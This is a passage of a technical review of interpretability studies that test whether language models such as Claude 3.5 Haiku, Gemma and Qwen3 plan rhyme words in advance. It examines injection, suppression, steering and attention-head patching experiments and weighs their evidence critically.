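One poem begins "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". Without intervention, the model's second line was "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Another poem begins "There once was a bot named Claude". For this poem, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", and injecting "rabbit" produced "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

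The line about pages that hop and bounce is a good example of writing towards an ending, because those verbs make sense only if a rabbit follows. The others are weaker examples. Three of the four "green" lines end in an adjective followed by "and green", and three of the four "rabbit" lines use a comparison with "like a". The comparisons fit the graph for the carrot couplet, in which "rabbit" features promoted comparison features. But phrases like these can attach a green thing or a rabbit to almost any sentence, so ending on the injected word requires the model to plan backward over only the last few words.

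Seventy per cent of 25 is 17.5, so the figure can't be an exact count of poems. The published examples give each poem both a "green" line and a "rabbit" line, which suggests that the researchers tried both words on every poem. If so, 70 per cent would be 35 successes in 50 trials. But they might instead have rounded 68 or 72 per cent, for example, or sampled several lines for each poem.

If the 50 trials were independent, 35 successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 81 per cent for the success rate. They probably aren't fully independent, because some first lines may be easier to redirect than others. If "green" and "rabbit" always succeeded or failed together on a given poem, there would effectively be only 25 trials, and the interval would widen to roughly 50 to 84 per cent. The injection probably works at least half the time on poems like these, but the sample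 is too small for a much more precise estimate.

One of the published "rabbit" lines does not end in "rabbit". After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The poem may be among the successes because its "green" line did end in "green". If the researchers also counted "hare" as a success for "rabbit", their scoring was looser than they described, and the rate for the exact word would be slightly lower than 70 per cent.

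Given the choice of "hare", the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word, in which case the model still has to choose between "rabbit", "hare" and perhaps "bunny" at the end of the line. "Hare" doesn't rhyme with "fall", so the sound of the first line can't explain this choice. A plan for a rhyming couplet has to specify more than an animal, since "hare" wouldn't rhyme with "grab it". One line isn't enough to establish how often the feature works this way, but it is a reason not to assume that a "planned-word feature" always stands for one word.

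Lindsey and colleagues don't report a baseline for the 25 poems. Without any injection, few couplets about the moon or boxes of books would end on "rabbit", so chance can't plausibly explain the 70 per cent. More useful baselines would be the same injections at another token, or an unrelated feature injected at the newline token with the same strength. They also don't describe the 30 per cent of cases that failed, in which the model might have kept its original rhyme because the injection didn't replace its plan, or written nonsense because the injection damaged its ability to write.

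### What injection adds to suppression

Suppression is better evidence than injection that the model normally uses a plan. If suppressing "rabbit" changes both the ending and the words that lead to it, the model was probably using "rabbit" for both. Injection could succeed even if the model had only learned to continue texts about rabbits and never used a "rabbit" feature to find a rhyme.

The 25-poem test suggests that injection can work without a visible plan. If only about half of these poems had planned-word features, as in the poems that Lindsey and colleagues investigated overall, that half would account for about 25 of the 50 trials. At least ten of the 35 successes would then have come from poems in which the CLT revealed no plan. Unless the CLT missed a plan in those poems, injecting a planned word can work even when the model wouldn't have planned one itself.

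The injections are harder to interpret because "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" or with the last word of any of the four published poems. "Rabbit" doesn't rhyme with those last words either. The injection therefore overrides the rhyme instead of supplying another one. This could be strong evidence for planning, because if the model takes its rhyme entirely from the newline token, replacing the plan there should remove the rhyme, and nothing later in the line would restore it. But the model might also have a second mechanism that looks for a rhyme at the end of the line, and the injection might have been strong enough to overpower it.

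The strength of the injection would help to decide between these readings, but Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues gave no number for it. They did report one for another experiment in the same work, in which they made Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms when asked for antonyms by suppressing one group of features and injecting another. They injected the synonym features at six times their activation in a real request for a synonym, a strength they called unnatural, and the output switched at about four times. Injecting "green" would be weak evidence about how the model handles its own plans if it needed similar force, but much stronger evidence if it worked at the level found in poems that really do end on "green".

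Suppression may change a line simply by disrupting the model. General disruption is a poor explanation for the injection results, because injecting "green" into a poem produces "green" and injecting "rabbit" into the same poem produces "rabbit". The injections also cover 25 poems, whereas the published suppression results are stronger evidence but concern only the carrot couplet. The suppression results make a good case that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit", and a weaker one that it usually plans its rhymes.

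### Newer Claude models

The closest repetition on a newer model came in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Instead of a CLT, they used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other turns the text back into a vector. The researchers train the pair to recover the original vector as closely as possible.

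For the newline token after "grab it", the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the rhyme. It also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this phrase to show that such explanations can be wrong, so the mentions of a rabbit needed a causal test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited versions into vectors and subtracted one from the other, which gave a direction Δ pointing from the old plan to the new one. They then changed the residual stream h at the newline token, at a single layer:

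h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength is α, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as h. At α = 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The intervention was better at removing the old ending than at producing a clean new line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering worked roughly 50 per cent of the time. In their appendix, they add that fewer than 80 per cent of completions ended on "mouse" or "house", because some of the text partly degenerated. One completion included "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may reconstruct it imperfectly.

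This experiment combines suppression and injection in one vector, so it can't show how much each contributed. The edit also changed carrots to cheese, which could have led the model to "mouse" without any plan for the rhyme word. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", just as "green" doesn't. The line about the ferocious mouse isn't much evidence of backward planning either, because "His hunger was like a starving mouse" would have worked just as well.

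Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing the whole newline vector with the one built from the edited text. This didn't change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism, it consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku result supports the original finding without depending on the CLT or on anyone's choice of features. The failure on Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. The newer model may store its plan elsewhere, or the reconstructed vector may have lost the relevant information.

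Even a successful edit doesn't establish what the newline vector represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to other experiments with the method. Steering can show that a state is causally connected to a choice, but the state could be a belief, a disposition towards a particular output or something else, and each would respond to steering in the same direction. In the couplet, the vector might contain a plan for how the line should end, or only a tendency to mention a mouse at some point. Distinguishing between these requires evidence about where the word appears and how the earlier words change.

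A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes a test with two words that both rhyme with the first line. Its method finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. The direction reflects how much a small change raises the probability that the model will produce that token, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was prominent at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest unchanged, and the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

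Since "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", a representation of the rhyming sound alone couldn't explain the difference. The intervention changed which word the model used, and the word before it changed to match. The tests with "green" and "mouse" couldn't rule out an explanation based on sound alone, because those words broke the rhyme. However, the researchers made the exchange at every token position, so "light" was already present at the position where the model produced "morning". "Morning light" is a common phrase, so the model could have written "morning" because of that local association rather than a plan stored at the newline token.

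This result also comes from only one couplet, so it doesn't show that the method would work on most poems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a larger test of the same kind of exchange on 50 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's default model. Neither of the 2026 studies reports testing the rhyme intervention at different tokens, so the evidence that it works only at the newline token in a Claude model still comes from the carrot couplet on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

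## August 2025 to January 2026: the first open-weight tests

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the researchers found no sign that it had planned the word "habit". In January 2026, *What's the plan?* reported planned rhymes in all 23 open-weight models in its comparison, the smallest of which has one billion parameters. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Nainani and colleagues tested for a plan to use a particular word, whereas most of the later experiments tested for a plan to use a particular rhyming sound.

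### Looking for a plan to write "habit"

Nainani and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector into a small number of active features and rebuilds the vector from them, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. The researchers used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already released for the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer.

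The researchers define a model as planning a later word if some feature at an earlier token passes two tests. They call one test future-token encoding. An active feature adds a vector in a fixed direction to the model's state, and the researchers convert this vector directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The feature passes if the later word is among the highest-scoring tokens, which in their examples means the top ten.

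In the other test, precursor influence, the researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's vector at the earlier token and let the model continue writing. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between that one and the later word changes, and the later word disappears. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, for example, a "rabbit" feature at the newline token would pass if subtracting it after "His hunger was" replaced "like", changed some of the following words and removed "rabbit".

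If a feature promotes the later word but has an effect only immediately before the model writes it, Nainani and colleagues count it as improvisation. They label a case "can't say" when the later word already appears in the prompt, since the model might be copying it, or when the intervention turns the text into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every token would take too long, so the researchers first narrow the search. For each token the model writes, they find a small set of features that can largely reproduce the prediction with all the others set to zero. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and token. They discard those that don't promote any later word, group the rest by the word they promote, and subtract a whole group at a time.

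They ran this search on each prediction leading up to "habit" in Gemma's line, but no set of features passed both tests. They then looked through the roughly 26,000 features involved in predicting "habit" itself. One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" had a causal effect only at the last step.

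This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The sound comes from "grab it", the idea of a compulsion comes from "had to", and the model combines the two when it needs a rhyme word. Gemma's line also reads as if the model wrote it this way, because "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit.

The same search did find planning when Gemma 2 2B wrote computer programs, so it can detect planning in a model of this size. Nainani and colleagues applied it to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved. They could label 24 of the tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers 1. After writing "sorted(marks", the model added a comma and then specified item 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", it closed the bracket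 instead, and the program sorted by the wrong item.

But at least one of these positive results looks wrong. In a task that begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the researchers trace the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to a feature on the word "find". At that point Gemma had not yet read the words "tetrahedral number", so the feature can't have been a plan for the formula. Subtracting it may still have disrupted the formula for some other reason. This apparent error makes the other positive results from the same criteria less convincing, but it doesn't weaken the negative result on the poem.

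The negative result is limited to one prompt and one line. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the instruction-tuned version wrote the poem. The autoencoders also cover only MLP outputs, so they may miss information that attention moves between tokens. Nainani and colleagues therefore call improvisation a working hypothesis.

The search's most important limit is that future-token encoding requires a feature to promote a specific later word. A feature for the sound "et" could influence the whole line and still fail this test, because "habit" might not be among its top ten tokens. Gemma's circuit contained such sound features. The search therefore gives some evidence that Gemma 2 2B didn't plan "habit", but much less evidence that it didn't prepare for a rhyme with "grab it".

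### Moving a couplet to another rhyme family

*What's the plan?*, a paper by Jim Maar, Denis Paperno, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, defines planning more broadly. In forward planning, a model encodes properties of a later goal token in its representation at an earlier token. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. The paper counts planning as successful if the representation causally affects the goal token and if the tokens in between make the goal token more likely.

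These two parts resemble Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the word "properties" makes the definition easier to satisfy. Rhyming with "brick" is a property of "trick", so a model can count as planning forward even if, at the end of the first line, it represents only the sound "-ick" and has not chosen between "trick", "thick" and "stick".

The researchers chose ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each family, 1,050 in total, and set aside 20 per family for testing. They checked the other 85 by hand. When too many lines in a family ended in the same word, they replaced the whole set with five lines for each of 17 different words. A set of lines that mostly ended in "night" would have taught them about that word, or about darkness, rather than the sound.

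They tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Almost all came in both a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

To steer a model from one rhyme family to another, the researchers record its residual stream at a chosen token, either the last word or the newline token, for the 85 training lines in each family. They average each set and take the difference:

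s = 1.5 × (average for the new family − average for the old family)

They then add s to the residual stream at that one token, in one layer, while the model reads a first line it hasn't been steered on before. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the averaging and uses the same set of lines twice, but the accompanying text describes a difference of averages.)

For example, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers at each token, and the averages were (4, 1) for lines ending in -ick and (2, 5) for lines ending in -ain. The difference is (−2, 4), and multiplying it by 1.5 gives s = (−3, 6). If a new line ending in "brick" has the vector (5, 1), steering adds s and changes it to (2, 7).

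With a multiplier of 1, the result would be (3, 5). The "brick" line started one unit to the right of the average -ick line and would end up one unit to the right of the average -ain line. The vector thus changes the rhyme family while preserving what makes this line different from others, such as its being about a house. A multiplier of 1.5 overshoots, since the second number becomes 7 and the average -ain line has 5. The researchers found that 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results than 1, and suggest that the extra strength compensates for errors in estimating the vector.

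In one of their examples, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, the model continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering from -ick to -ain, it wrote "And stood for years, enduring wind and rain".

This method needs no transcoder and no hand-labelled features, which made it possible to compare many models. On Manifund, a website for funding projects, the team put its computing costs at 600 to 800 dollars. The strongest models needed only a few training lines, and sometimes only a single pair, while weaker models benefited from more.

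For each model, the researchers sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines in a family, or 1,000 couplets per family. They did this without steering and again with steering for 20 pairs of families, then counted how often the rhyme word belonged to the right family. In most models, steered lines ended with a word from the new family about as often as unsteered lines ended with one from the original family. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, where the steered rate was substantially lower. These two models were also the worst at rhyming without steering.

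Comparing the steered rate with the model's normal rhyming rate is sensible, because a model that rhymes only half the time can't be expected to follow a new rhyme every time. But for each model and pair of families, the researchers used whichever layer and token gave the largest effect, so the rates show what steering can achieve at best. If they chose the layer and token using the same 20 lines they tested on, the rates would also be slightly too high.

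The exact method of finding the vector doesn't seem to matter much. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers found one sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and another that responds to words rhyming with "deep". They used the difference between the two to steer a couplet whose first line ends in "weep". The model switched to an -ight rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts, with lines such as "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". Steering with the weights of a probe trained to recognise rhyme families also worked in the examples they give.

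### Testing the words before the rhyme word

A model could follow the new rhyme without changing anything else in the line, so the researchers use a "regeneration test" to look for backward planning. They delete the first line and the rhyme word from a finished couplet and ask the model to supply the next word. Without the first line, the model has no cue that it is writing verse or which rhyme it needs. If it still tends to choose a word from the original rhyme family, the rest of the second line must be making those words more likely.

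For the "brick" couplet, the model would be given only "And stood for years, enduring every" and might write "storm" or "season" as easily as "trick". The steered version, "And stood for years, enduring wind and", makes "rain" a much more likely ending. A model that wrote its lines without regard to the rhyme would produce few lines like the steered one, and its regenerated words would fall in the right rhyme family only by chance.

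Some rhyme families are common enough to turn up by chance fairly often. The researchers therefore measured how often the regenerated words belonged to the other nine families and took the average as the chance level. All the models scored above this level on unsteered couplets. With steering, the regenerated words belonged to the new family at close to the unsteered rate. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also similar for individual families.

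The unsteered result alone is limited evidence of planning, because a poem's subject could produce the same pattern. First lines that end in "night" are often about the night, and a second line on the same subject may well end in "light" or "bright" even if the model never prepared a rhyme. Comparing the result with other rhyme families doesn't rule this out.

The steered result largely rules out the first line's subject as the explanation for the rhyme. If the first line is about a brick house, for example, its subject can't explain why the second line leads to "rain". The steering vector could still carry some meaning from the lines about rain, pain and trains used to make it, but averaging over many different words should remove most of this. The best evidence for backward planning in *What's the plan?* is that steering changes both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it.

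The test doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. "Wind and" is enough to make "rain" likely, so a model could pass by planning its ending only two words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen, who studied Qwen3 models at about the same time, concluded that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

Other measurements suggest that the influence sometimes starts earlier. Gemma 2 9B continued the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, and the rest of the steered line leads naturally to "light".

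To measure this more generally, the researchers compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the same second line. They counted how often the most likely next token changed, and how often the whole probability distribution changed by more than a fixed amount. In one Gemma 3 27B couplet steered from -ee to -ight, the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", although the distribution barely changed overall. The larger changes came later in the line.

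Larger models generally scored higher on these measures, and instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models. Models that rhymed well also tended to show more signs of planning. But among couplets that reliably rhymed, an earlier influence was not associated with better rhyming. In some cases it did harm, because the model used a suitable rhyme word before the line's natural end.

### The last word and the newline token

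Steering worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. At the newline token, it had a strong effect only in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked in the middle layers. Size alone can't explain this, because Qwen3 32B is larger than either. Even in these two models, steering was slightly less effective at the newline token than at the last word.

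Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning site was the newline token, so Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the open models that most resemble it in this respect. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other models, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyse activations on the last word's token, which may matter in Claude too.

Steering at the last word is also harder to interpret than steering at the newline token. In the lower layers, the vector at "brick" presumably still represents the word itself, including its sound. Adding the difference between -ain and -ick may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in a word like "pain". The rhyme word would then change even in a model that does no planning, because such a model would choose its rhyme at the end of the second line by attending to the altered sound.

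For most of the 23 models, the case for planning therefore depends on the words before the rhyme word. If these also change in a way that leads to the new rhyme, the model must have been using the sound while it was still writing the line. Whether the sound of "brick" counts as a plan depends partly on the definition. The sound is a memory of text the model has already processed, but it is also a property of the word the model has yet to write, which is all the definition of forward planning requires.

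The researchers ruled out the trivial explanation that all the words in a family end in the same token and steering just replaces that token with another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, and about half are in Llama and Qwen. When the researchers kept only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model, the results hardly changed.

Sparse-autoencoder features are consistent with the difference between the models. In Gemma 2 9B, the -ight feature that the researchers used for steering is active on words such as "light" and on the newline token after a first line ending in such a word. It is not active on the line break at the end of the couplet, where no further rhyme is needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, which can't be steered at the newline token, they found an -ight feature that is active on the words but not on the newline token. The comparison covers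 only one feature per model, so it is suggestive at best.

The researchers also tested Gemma 3 27B without steering, by preventing later tokens from attending to the last word, the newline token or both. The model rhymed poorly when they blocked both. It still rhymed well when they blocked only one, though the regeneration scores were highest when they blocked neither. The newline token must have received its information about the rhyme from the last word, so the block presumably still let the newline token attend to that word.

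Like suppression, this experiment tests what the model normally uses. It indicates that Gemma 3 27B can get its rhyme from either the last word or the newline token. Suppressing a plan only at the newline token could therefore fail even if the plan was there, because the model could still get the same information from the last word. The researchers give a similar reason for the weaker effect of steering at the newline token. Some of the original rhyme information probably comes directly from the last word and works against the steering.

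### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Anthropic's attribution graphs took attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain how the plan for "rabbit" reached the end of the line. *What’s the plan?* examined this step in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, are mostly responsible for it.

They steered the model at the newline token in layer 27 and chose a point in the second line where steering strongly affected the next word. There, they compared the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the first tokens of the steered and unsteered completions. Then they removed the steering and used activation patching to replace the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. If the heads carry the rhyme information, patching them should have nearly the same effect as steering the whole model.

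The table shows the results for four couplets. A positive number means that the model prefers the steered completion.

| Last word | Unsteered completion | Steered completion | No steering | Full steering | Two heads patched | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
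| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

In the "brick" couplet, full steering raises the difference from −2.6 to 5.48, a change of 8.08. Patching the two heads raises it by 7.21, 89 per cent as much. Without steering, "every" is about 13 times as likely as "sun". With full steering, "sun" is about 240 times as likely as "every", and with only the two heads patched, it is about 100 times as likely.

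The percentages can mislead. In the last row, patching recovers 66 per cent of the effect in the "height" couplet, but the difference remains negative, so the original completion is still more likely. The two heads are clearly important, but something else also carries part of the steering effect.

Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline token. They do so at every token of the second line, but they contribute significantly to the next word only at certain points, mostly towards the end. This partly answers the question about timing that the attribution graphs left open. In Gemma 2 9B, these heads make the rhyme information available throughout the second line, so other parts of the model must determine when it affects the output. Those parts are most likely the MLPs in layers 30 to 39, since patching their outputs reproduces almost all of the effect of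 steering.

These results come from four couplets in one model, at points where the researchers already knew that steering had a large effect. Patching with steered activations shows only that the heads transmit the injected rhyme. They very probably transmit the model's own rhyme in the same way, because they attend to the same two tokens. Testing this would require disabling the heads in an unsteered model and seeing whether it stops rhyming.

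### Steering towards "night" or "light"

An appendix to *What’s the plan?* describes an attempt to steer towards a specific word rather than a rhyme family. The researchers chose "night" and "light", which rhyme, so a vector for the sound alone couldn't favour either word.

They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 20 couplets ending in each word, with first lines that strongly suggested that word. They then had the model under test write 500 second lines for each first line and kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80 per cent of the time, which left a handful for each word. They used these to calculate a steering vector at the newline token and tested it on a new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", with 500 samples.

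Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50 in Gemma 3 27B, the two models in which newline steering works best. Both effects are smaller than those the researchers obtained with rhyme families. They report that similar experiments gave similar results, and suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

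This is weak support for a trend with size. The two models belong to different generations, so Gemma 3 27B may do better because of how Google trained it rather than because it is three times as large. The documented result also comes from a single test line. According to the Manifund page, the team had planned to repeat all its experiments with specific words, which would have been a much better comparison.

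The vectors were computed from a small number of first lines, which could have made the effects too small. A few examples were enough for rhyme families in the most capable models, but the difference between "night" and "light" is probably subtler and harder to estimate than the difference between -ight and -ick. The effects may also overstate planning for a specific word, because a first line that strongly suggests "night" is likely to mention stars or sleep, and one that suggests "light" may mention the sun or a lamp. The vector could therefore push the second line towards darkness or brightness, and the rhyme word would follow from the subject.

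Even so, the appendix affects how to interpret the main results. Most of the evidence that these models plan their rhymes concerns the sound of the ending. When the researchers tested whether a model had also prepared a particular word with that sound, they found a modest effect in one model and a moderate effect in the other. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, involved particular words such as "rabbit", "habit" and "green".

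A model may be more likely to prepare a specific word when there are few to choose from. Dozens of common words rhyme with "tight", but a question about a large land animal with a trunk has only one sensible answer. The same researchers steered all 23 models on short questions with one-word answers, such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering at the end of the question towards a noun that starts with a consonant made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often. But the article comes immediately before the noun and depends only on its first sound, so this is a much easier case than a couplet. Gemma 2 9B's two rhyming heads also contributed little to answering questions, which suggests that the model has no general planning mechanism that it uses for both tasks.

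### Improvisation at two billion parameters, planning at one billion

It would be odd if models with one billion parameters planned their rhymes and Gemma 2 2B did not. The Manifund page doesn't list Gemma 2 2B, so the two studies may not have tested any of the same models. But it lists Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model from the same company, so a difference between the models is probably not the main reason their findings differ.

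The definitions explain more, because the same behavior can correctly be called planning under one and improvisation under the other. If Gemma 2 2B represents the sound of "grab it" at the end of the first line and uses it to choose slightly more suitable words as it writes the second, that counts as forward and backward planning under the definition in *What's the plan?*. Nainani and colleagues would classify it as improvisation, because their search would find no feature that promotes "habit" before the end of the line.

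The studies also differ in how small an effect they can detect. If a small model's regenerated words belonged to the right rhyme family 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance, 1,000 couplets would yield 120 such words instead of 50, a clear difference. But in most of those couplets, the rhyme would have no visible influence on the earlier words. Nainani and colleagues examined one line and required an intervention to change the next word, a later word and the ending. They could easily have missed an influence this small, or picked a couplet in which it was absent.

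Nainani and colleagues also looked only at features of the MLP outputs, whereas a steering vector can include anything in the residual stream. Steering in the small models works at the last word and in the lower layers, where much of the information about sound may come directly from the word itself.

Two experiments could easily test the disagreement. The first would steer Gemma 2 2B from one rhyme family to another and run the regeneration test on its lines, to see whether it prepares the sound. The second would apply the search for specific words to Gemma 2 9B, which also has public sparse autoencoders, to see whether a model with a strong rhyme representation at the newline token passes the stricter test. On present evidence, small open models most plausibly carry the rhyming sound forward, where it influences the line a little, and they usually select the word itself late.

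## April 2026: rhyme circuits in Qwen3 models

In Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Hanna and Ameisen found a rhyming mechanism that operates mostly late in the second line. The model starts the line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, it attends back to the first line for the rhyming sound, then picks a word with that sound. Their paper, published at ICLR 2026, covers five instruction-tuned models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used the same kind of attribution graph as Lindsey and colleagues, but with public per-layer transcoders, each with 163,840 features, instead of a cross-layer transcoder.

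### Why both kinds of planning need a causal test

Hanna and Ameisen require an intervention to show both forward and backward planning, because a model could produce the same finished line by writing "like a starving" with no ending prepared and then choosing "rabbit" to fit.

Probing can't settle the matter either. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task from Dong and colleagues, in which a probe at the end of a prompt predicts which of four animals a story will introduce. On Llama 3 8B, the probes did about as well as in the original study. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and patched the last token's activations, in every layer, from one prompt into the other. If those activations determined the animal, the story should have introduced the other prompt's animal. This happened less than 10 per cent of the time in every model they patched, and usually the animal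 didn't change at all.

The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the experiment doesn't rule out that something earlier, such as the story's opening sentence, already favoured one animal. But it suggests that a good probe score at one token is poor evidence that the model relies on that token. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the models prepare for the animal. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and "small, curious" would suit almost any animal in a children's story.

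Hanna and Ameisen did find planning in a task that requires looking only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and it can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless the noun already has some influence. Of the 458 descriptions in the dataset, 105 call for "an". Qwen3 14B got more than 80 per cent of these right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the 14B graphs, features for "accountant" are active at "is" and activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five on examples that a model had got wrong, the probability rose, which didn't happen with randomly chosen features. Both interventions had much weaker effects when all other features were frozen, so the features for "accountant"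 seem to work largely through the features for "an", and not just because their own vectors favour that article.

### The couplets

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen3 32B for first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 after checking them by hand. (Their appendix mentions five samples per prompt, which would give at most 215 lines, so it probably leaves out part of the procedure.) The lines were new, so the models were unlikely to be completing couplets they had memorised. They then told each model to write only the next line, and always took the most likely token.

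The researchers scored the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. A perfect rhyme needed the same vowel and final consonants, and a looser score required only the same vowel. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", Qwen3 14B wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", a perfect rhyme. The 8B model's line, "A love that time cannot undo", matches only the vowel, and the smallest model's line ended in "sing", which meets neither standard. Across the dataset, Qwen3 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80 per cent.

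These mediocre scores limit what the experiments can show. A model that misses two in five rhymes without any intervention will also miss many after an intervention, whether or not it plans its rhymes.

To see how the models produced successful rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen computed an attribution graph for the rhyme word in each of up to 100 rhyming couplets per model.

### From "stayed" to "laid"

Their main example is a couplet by Qwen3 14B. The first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Hanna and Ameisen describe the circuit behind "laid" as follows:

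1. At "stayed", features for the end of a line of poetry are active, along with features for the rhyming sound. The model has no single feature for "-ayed". It represents the vowel and the final "d" separately.
2. The model writes the beginning of the second line with little planning.
3. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features mark the place to attend to.
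4. Attention carries the sound information forward, so that similar rhyming features become active in the second line. They stay active until they lead the model to write a word with that sound, here "laid".
5. End-of-line features then become active again, and the model ends the line.

The graphs alone couldn't establish the third step, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested both groups of line-ending features by changing them while the model ran. They called a feature "end-of-line" if its strongest activations mostly came immediately before a line break, and "near-end-of-line" if they mostly came two to four tokens before one.

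| Features | Where they changed them | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | Early in the second line and onwards | 5 | The line ends too soon |
| End of line | After the finished couplet | −5 | The line runs on |
| End of line | End of the first line | −5 | Less than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Near end of line | Early in the second line and onwards | 5 | The rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
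| Near end of line | From the end of the first line onwards | −5 | Less than 20% of lines rhyme |

The figures for rhyming apply to every model except the smallest, and all the couplets rhymed before the intervention. The lines that no longer rhymed were still fluent, so the interventions probably didn't just damage the model. When Hanna and Ameisen kept the near-end-of-line features switched on, the model sometimes wrote one rhyme after another, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

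Hanna and Ameisen also looked for the attention heads involved. In each model, they picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the near-end-of-line features. They then redirected this attention, in those five heads only, to the first token of the prompt, where it has little effect. The models rhymed much less often, but still about 20 to 30 percentage points more often than with the features themselves suppressed. Other heads probably carry some of the rhyme information too.

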